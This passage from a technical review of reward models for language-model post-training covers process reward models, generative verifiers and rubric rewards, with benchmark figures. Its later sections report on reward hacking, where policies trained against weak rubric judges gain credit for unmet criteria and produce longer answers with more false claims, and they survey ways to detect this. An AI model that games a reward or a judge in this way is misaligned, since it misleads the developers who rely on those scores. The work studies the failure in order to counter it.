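This large gain on partial responses did not lead to a better policy. After PPO, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained with the new reward model in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 34.3%. However, only the final score served as the reward, so individual steps were not rewarded. The intermediate scores helped PPO estimate how much reward to expect. The benefit was efficiency, since using one frozen model to provide both the reward and the estimates cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

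Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, extend the implicit approach to agents, language models that act over several turns by running code, searching or using other tools. The original derivation assumes that the policy's own words determine what comes next, which isn't true when a user or a website replies. Oh's team prove that the probability ratio still measures something useful in that case, the advantage of an action a in a situation s:

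A(s, a) = β · ln(π*(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

Here π* is the ideal policy for the reward and π₀ is the starting model. The advantage is how much better an action is than the result expected under the policy in that situation. The logarithm is +0.69 if training raises an action's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and −1.10 if training lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1. In practice, the team compare a publicly released model with its base version, so they don't have to do any further training.

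Using these scores to choose among eight attempts raised Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate on four sets of agent tasks to 62.1%, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 54.9% for ThinkPRM-14B, a trained PRM. The team chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates the result, though they report that one fixed rule also beat the other methods. The scores require a policy that reinforcement learning has already improved, so they are better suited to selection and monitoring than to producing that policy.

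### From maths to agents

One of DeepSeek's objections is less serious for agents, because their actions divide their work into natural steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, April 2026) presents DataPRM, a PRM for data analysis. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) derives step labels from the internal workings of mixture-of-experts models. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a PRM that reads the rest of a solution before scoring a step. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that rewards agents for intermediate results that pass automatic checks.

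| Paper | Error detection | Selection or search | Trained policy | Gain over outcome rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu and colleagues | No benchmark score | Yes | Yes | Better on both test sets |
| Deng and colleagues | Only against other PRMs' scores | Yes, by revising solutions | No | Not compared |
| *GPRM* | Yes | Yes | No | Not compared |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | 3.1 and 2.3 points on average |

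A step can look like a mistake until later steps show its purpose, so GPRM takes the later steps as input. It also uses its own earlier judgments and writes an analysis before judging each step. Without the later steps, an early version's F1 on ProcessBench fell from 72.3 to 56.3. The finished 4-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.8. The abstract reports a 5.4-point lead over strong baselines, but the paper's results table also lists GenPRM-7B at 74.3. The table omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had scored 73.5 almost two years earlier.

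GPRM's selection results give more support for using error detection to evaluate PRMs. The 14-billion-parameter version chose correctly among eight solutions 51.0% of the time, compared with 48.0% for a majority vote. Nine PRMs have both selection results in this paper and a known ProcessBench score, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.90. The nine range from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation more likely, and two of them are versions of GPRM.

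In a step-by-step search, GPRM's lead over the next-best PRM grew to 5.6 points. The search had to complete every candidate solution before GPRM could score its next step, which increased the number of tokens by 72%. Reinforcement learning would avoid most of these extra tokens because the policy writes complete solutions anyway, but the team didn't try it.

Deng's team used a signal that a mixture-of-experts model already produces. For each token, a router assigns probabilities to the experts and uses only the top few. The team found that steps were more reliable when these top experts had a larger share of the probability, especially at the start of the step, and when that share varied less within the step. They combined these three measurements into a score and trained a separate PRM to predict it. At test time, the PRM identifies the weakest step and the policy rewrites the solution from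 there. This method beat the best competing PRM by an average of 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the policy.

These scores may not work as rewards. The team rescales each measurement to a range of 0 to 1 within each solution, so even a flawless solution has a lowest-scoring step. The scores show which step of a solution to rewrite, but they give little information about which of two solutions is better, and GRPO depends on that comparison.

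### Policies trained with process rewards

Qiu's team first tested existing PRMs on data analysis and found two kinds of mistake. The PRMs missed code that ran without an error message but gave a wrong result. They also penalized useful exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error and correcting it. DataPRM runs its own code to check results, and scores a correctable mistake 0.5 instead of 0.

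Skill at finding errors in maths didn't carry over to this work. On DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, these are the success rates when each method chose among 4, 8 or 16 attempts:

| Chosen by | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 31.6% | 31.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
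| DataPRM (4 billion parameters) | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has more than twice the Math-Shepherd PRM's F1 on ProcessBench, but it did worse here, and its results declined as the number of attempts grew. A ProcessBench score is therefore a poor guide to performance outside mathematics. DataPRM's advantage was smaller on ScienceAgentBench, where it beat a language-model judge by one task out of 78 at 16 attempts.

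The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Half of the reward came from the final answer and half from DataPRM's average step score. The policy scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, higher on both than a policy trained on outcomes alone.

If DataPRM's score for the last step disagrees with the actual outcome, the outcome replaces it, which probably protects the policy from DataPRM's mistakes. With five steps and an outcome of either 0 or 1, a correct solution gets at least 0.6 and a wrong one at most 0.4. DataPRM can therefore rank correct solutions against each other, and wrong ones against each other, but it cannot rank a wrong solution above a correct one.

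Ranking solutions with the same outcome is useful because a group whose solutions all get the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time. Xu's team make the same argument for their process rewards. These rewards for steps are verifiable because they come from fixed checks, such as whether an equation in the working holds or a quotation appears in its source, rather than from a PRM.

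Adding the checks to outcome rewards raised average accuracy on five test sets from 45.0% to 48.0% with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, and from 51.4% to 53.7% with the 9-billion-parameter model. Some of the individual gains were tiny. On AIME 2025, the smaller policy solved two more of the 30 problems and the larger solved one more. The paper's title refers to long tasks, but the team describe their test tasks as short.

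They also tried a language-model judge in place of the checks, which is closer to an ordinary PRM. It raised the smaller policy's average to 46.4%, about half the gain from the checks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, they separated the two kinds of reward. The process reward in this test checked the policy's evidence against the correct evidence:

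| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (the starting policy) | 46.8% |
| Process only | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome and process | 61.4% |

Even with nearly ideal step labels, training on process rewards alone barely improved the policy's ability to answer correctly, though adding them to outcome rewards gained 3.7 points. This seems to conflict with PURE, where PRM scores alone matched verifiable rewards. The results probably differ because the rewards measure different things. The last step of a maths solution states the answer, so a PRM's step scores also cover the outcome, whereas an agent on HotpotQA can collect all the right evidence and still give the wrong answer.

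## Generative reward models and rubrics, and the surveys of them, 2024 to 2026

Answer checks and step labels work best on tasks with a known outcome. For open-ended requests, such as medical questions, developers increasingly use generative reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Some also supply a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the response. Written reasons and rubrics make a judgment easier to inspect, but only a few teams have tested whether they lead to better policies.

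### From a written verdict to a number

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, turn a generative model's verdict into a number by showing the model a problem and a solution, asking whether the answer is correct, and reading off the probability of the next token being "Yes":

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | problem x, solution y, question)

They fine-tuned the model with ordinary next-word prediction on solutions known to be correct or incorrect. When the model gave its verdict immediately, it selected solutions about as well as a discriminative verifier, or slightly better.

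It did better when it first wrote out a check of the solution. Two checks of the same solution can reach different verdicts, so the team usually sampled 32 and averaged the probability of "Yes". They call this majority voting, but averaging can give a different result from counting votes, as in this invented example with four checks per solution:

| Solution | P("Yes") after each check | "Yes" votes | Average |
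| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98, 0.97, 0.30, 0.35 | 2 of 4 | **0.65** |
| B | 0.55, 0.60, 0.55, 0.62 | **4 of 4** | 0.58 |

Counting selects B, while averaging selects A because two of its checks were almost certain.

In one of the paper's examples, two streaming services cost $10 each before a 20% discount. A wrong solution takes $10 as the price of both together and gets a total of $8. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the written checks gave it an average score of 0.0015.

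The abstract reports a rise from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, but the 73% is for a policy that answers once, with no selection. The gains are smaller when compared with a discriminative verifier choosing among 32 solutions. With verifiers trained only on grade-school problems, written checks raised the share of correct choices from 90.6% to 91.1% in elementary mathematics, from 53.0% to 56.1% in college mathematics and from 50.0% to 53.5% in abstract algebra.

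The generative verifier needs considerably more computation per solution. On MATH, it matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result with only 5 solutions. But it wrote 32 checks for each solution, or 160 in total. If a check is about as long as a solution, the generative method writes 165 texts and the discriminative one writes 32. Fewer checks may be enough, since a single check beat the discriminative verifier in college mathematics. Zhang and colleagues tested the verifier only for selecting among solutions and left reinforcement learning to future work.

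If a generative reward model only picks the better of two responses, a developer can use it to compare each policy response with a fixed reference response, giving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This reward doesn't reflect the margin, and its variance is 4p(1 − p), where p is the policy's chance of winning. The variance is 1 when p = 0.5 but only 0.19 when p = 0.95. Once the policy is much better than the reference responses, almost all its responses get the same reward, and training slows down for the reason Razin's team described.

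### Criteria written before the judgment

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes principles for judging responses to a request, then a critique based on them. It can score a single response, a pair or a longer list. Sampling it several times in parallel produces different principles and critiques, and a vote combines the results. A second "meta" reward model improves on the plain vote. Taking more samples from the 27-billion-parameter version improved performance more than using a larger model, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters.

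Each vote requires a full written judgment, so scoring the 128,000 responses in Frick's experiment with 32 votes each would take about 4.1 million judgments.

RM-R1, also from 2025, learns to write criteria and judge by them in a single process, according to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 on pairs made from RewardBench 2 and found accuracies of 84.2% and 87.1%. Qwen3-14B, a general language model less than half the size of either, reached 87.9% without any special training as a judge.

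As *EnGRICH* points out, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 are both trained largely on whether the final verdict is correct. That works well in mathematics, where a policy rarely gets the right answer by guessing. But a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so training also reinforces bad reasons that happen to come with a correct verdict.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

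Lai and colleagues found that two reward models with nearly identical pairwise accuracy can produce very different policies. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model, scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human votes in PPE. The team then used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the other policy's performance collapsed.

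The paper illustrates the likely cause with a user whose presentation went badly. One response is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, while the other is cold. A judge that picks the sympathetic response because of its bullet points is right on this pair, but during training the same judge could reward a policy for adding bullet points to a cold answer.

To measure this, the team had Gemini-3-Pro write reference reasons for every test pair. For HelpSteer3 it combined human reviewers' comments, and for the other two benchmarks it justified the known label. Gemini-3-Pro then checked whether each judge's reasons identified the same decisive factors. The resulting fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge has both the right verdict and matching reasons:

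fidelity = accuracy · (1 − s)

The share of correct verdicts with reasons that don't match is s. On HelpSteer3, s was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, so their fidelity scores were 30.6% and 44.5%. The two versions of RM-R1 scored 36.1% and 50.4% for fidelity, although their accuracies differed by only about 2 points.

Gemini-3-Pro had the highest fidelity, 73.7%, but it was compared with reference reasons it had written itself. The team checked its decisions against human annotators and found good agreement (an F1 of 0.90), but on only 53 cases, all from a single judge's output.

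The team also trained new reward models in two ways. One group earned a reward for every correct verdict. The other earned it only if the reasons matched too, a method the paper calls R-Align. Each reward model then trained the same Qwen3-8B policy, earning it +1 for beating a reference response and −1 otherwise, with a length limit. Policy quality is the average over eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and chat:

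| Reward model | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 fidelity | Policy quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the starting policy) | | | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
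| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Checking the reasons produced policies 2.1 and 2.3 points better than those from verdict-only training. The improvements over the starting policy were almost entirely in chat. With the best reward model, the score on Arena-Hard, a chat test, rose from 26.5 to 60.2, while the AIME25 score fell from 67.6 to 67.2. The reference reasons came from a much stronger model, so some of the benefit may come from that extra supervision.

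Across all the reward models used for training, fidelity on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with policy quality, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. The paper doesn't state how many reward models this covers, but its description implies seven: the six in the table and RRM-32B. A single collapsed policy can dominate such a small set. Leaving RRM-32B out and recalculating from the published scores changes the picture:

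| Benchmark | Accuracy, all | Fidelity, all | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better, at 0.90 against 0.81, but six reward models, all built on Qwen3, are far too few to establish that difference. The 14-billion-parameter model rewarded for verdicts had lower fidelity than the untrained one but produced a slightly better policy. RRM-32B's failure and the side-by-side training runs are therefore much stronger evidence for checking reasons than the correlation of 0.947.

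R-Align treats reasons as either matching or not, while *EnGRICH* gives partial credit by comparing a critique with a list of key points. With m points covered correctly, u missing and e misstated, the score is 2m/(2m + u + 2e). For example, three correct points, one missing and one misstated give 6/9, or 0.67. A critique earns this credit only if its verdict is also correct.

### Rubrics as a weighted sum

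DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles while judging. With a rubric reward, the criteria usually exist before the policy answers, and each has a weight. A language-model judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

R = Σ wₖ · sₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and an invented rubric has three criteria:

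| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns about bleeding | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If response C also recommends a dangerous dose of the safer painkiller, it still gets full marks, because no criterion covers doses. A developer can add a criterion with a negative weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which a response that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight. With a weight of −5 for a dangerous dose, A gets 12/15, or 0.80, while B and C both get 10/15, or 0.67. A, the best response, now ranks first, but C, which is dangerous, ties with B, which is only incomplete.

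Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this kind of compensation by marking some criteria as essential and giving zero reward to any response that fails one of them. They also use fixed checks instead of a judge wherever a criterion allows it. They tested the policies trained with this method on 15 tests that combine images and text. Compared with rewards that only check the final answer, the average score rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 with three different sets of training data. The gains were modest but consistent, although several parts of the method changed at once.

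The best-known work on rubric rewards is *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues (2025). They had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists relative improvements of 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert science questions, for policies based on Qwen2.5-7B. The survey's table doesn't name the baseline. A relative improvement of 31% would raise a score of 30 to about 39.

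Gunjal's team tried the weighted sum and a simpler alternative in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, the overall score worked better under the same conditions. Giving a single score lets the judge consider how criteria interact, but it doesn't show which criterion lowered a response's score.

In Shan and Shao's comparison, the weighted sum needs one judge call per criterion for each response, while the overall score needs one call per response. With 10 criteria and 16 responses per prompt, that would be 160 calls instead of 16. The extra calls are avoidable, because a judge can return its verdicts on all the criteria in one call, as in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

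### Policies that satisfy the rubric and get worse

A rubric reward can fail because the judge applies the criteria wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested both possibilities by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO. Their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger language models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each domain.

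Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share of criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit but which all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, accepted a claim the response only implied, or accepted a related but different claim. The strong judge made about one seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

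These runs offer some evidence that a more accurate judge trains a better policy. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. But the comparison used only two judges, with one training run for each combination of judge and subject, and no humans graded the final policies.

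Developers may be able to notice the decline without paying for a panel. The team had the policy write answers with the rubric, then measured how probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. The gap between the policy with the rubric and without it closes as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

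A stronger judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, a panel of three models using the rubric preferred it to the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

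The rubric weights may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something accounted for 90.2% of the total weight, and criteria that penalize errors or require the judge to verify a claim accounted for only 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The team presents this as a correlation because they didn't retrain with different weights.

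HealthBench also grades answers by rubrics, with about 76% of the rubric weight on things an answer should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues again found that judges preferred the untrained policy when comparing answers to HealthBench's questions without a rubric. A higher HealthBench score after rubric training, like the one Shan and Shao list for *Rubrics as Rewards*, is therefore weak evidence that the answers are better overall.

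Other teams are studying how to detect or prevent this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to fit one fixed list but can't supply a criterion that was missing from the start. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses that problem more directly by repairing rubrics before training.

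### What the two rubric surveys measure

*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* appeared in May 2026, three months after *R-Align* and less than two weeks after the paper by Mahmoud's team. Shan and Shao's survey followed in August. The same five questions put to the general surveys of 2025 give these answers:

| Survey | Cites studies of policy quality | Reports the findings | Own measurements | Compares by benchmark score | Evaluation advised |
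| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* | Frick's, Malik's and Mahmoud's | No | None | No | A unified framework for rubric quality |
| Shan and Shao | Mahmoud's | Yes, in detail | None | In an appendix, with a warning | A standardized benchmark; comparison with human preferences |

Neither survey cites *R-Align* or Wen's study. Both surveys mainly evaluate rubrics by their agreement with graders, though Shan and Shao also describe what happened to trained policies.

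*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* covers two kinds of measurement in most detail: how closely a generated rubric matches a human one, and how often the resulting verdicts match human preferences. It adds that performance on later tasks can also reveal a reward model's quality, and gives PPE as an example. But it describes PPE as a test of selecting the best of several responses, and omits the nine policies Frick's team trained to validate it. The survey also presents RewardBench 2 as a harder benchmark without mentioning its weak link to PPO results, which Malik's team had reported almost a year earlier. It cites Mahmoud's paper only in a sentence about the lack of theoretical work on rubrics.

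The survey notes that a judge can reach the right verdict with an incomplete rubric, and it calls for ways to evaluate the rubric separately. It does not cite *R-Align*, which had already tested a closely related idea on trained policies and would have given readers a method to start from.

Shan and Shao give a much clearer warning. They report the 85.8% and 78.4% preferences, the imbalance in the weights and the three kinds of judging mistake. But they define a discriminating rubric as one that gives accurate verdicts on held-out preference data, a test that wouldn't have exposed the problem in Mahmoud's experiment. Their table of results lists gains on RewardBench next to scores for trained policies, and includes Lightman's 78.2% on MATH without explaining that it is a selection result. They warn readers not to compare the rows, but the table doesn't separate results for selection, training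 and agreement with labels.

They also propose a way to monitor whether the meaning of a criterion changes during training:

drift = 1 − corr(scores at step t, scores at the start)

The correlation compares two sets of scores for the same fixed responses, so it can detect a change in the judge but not a policy that learns to exploit an unchanging one. A fixed judge gives those responses essentially the same scores throughout, and the drift stays near zero. Mahmoud's judges were fixed, so the measure would not have detected the rise from 39% to 65% in wrongly credited criteria. A developer has to grade the policy's new responses with an independent judge to detect such a rise.

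As a defence, Shan and Shao suggest averaging the reward over several plausible rubrics, a hypothesis they say still needs testing. Averaging could help when the rubrics have different gaps. If they all reward additional content and rarely penalize false claims, the average will too. Eisenstein's ensembles failed in a similar way when every member overrated lists.
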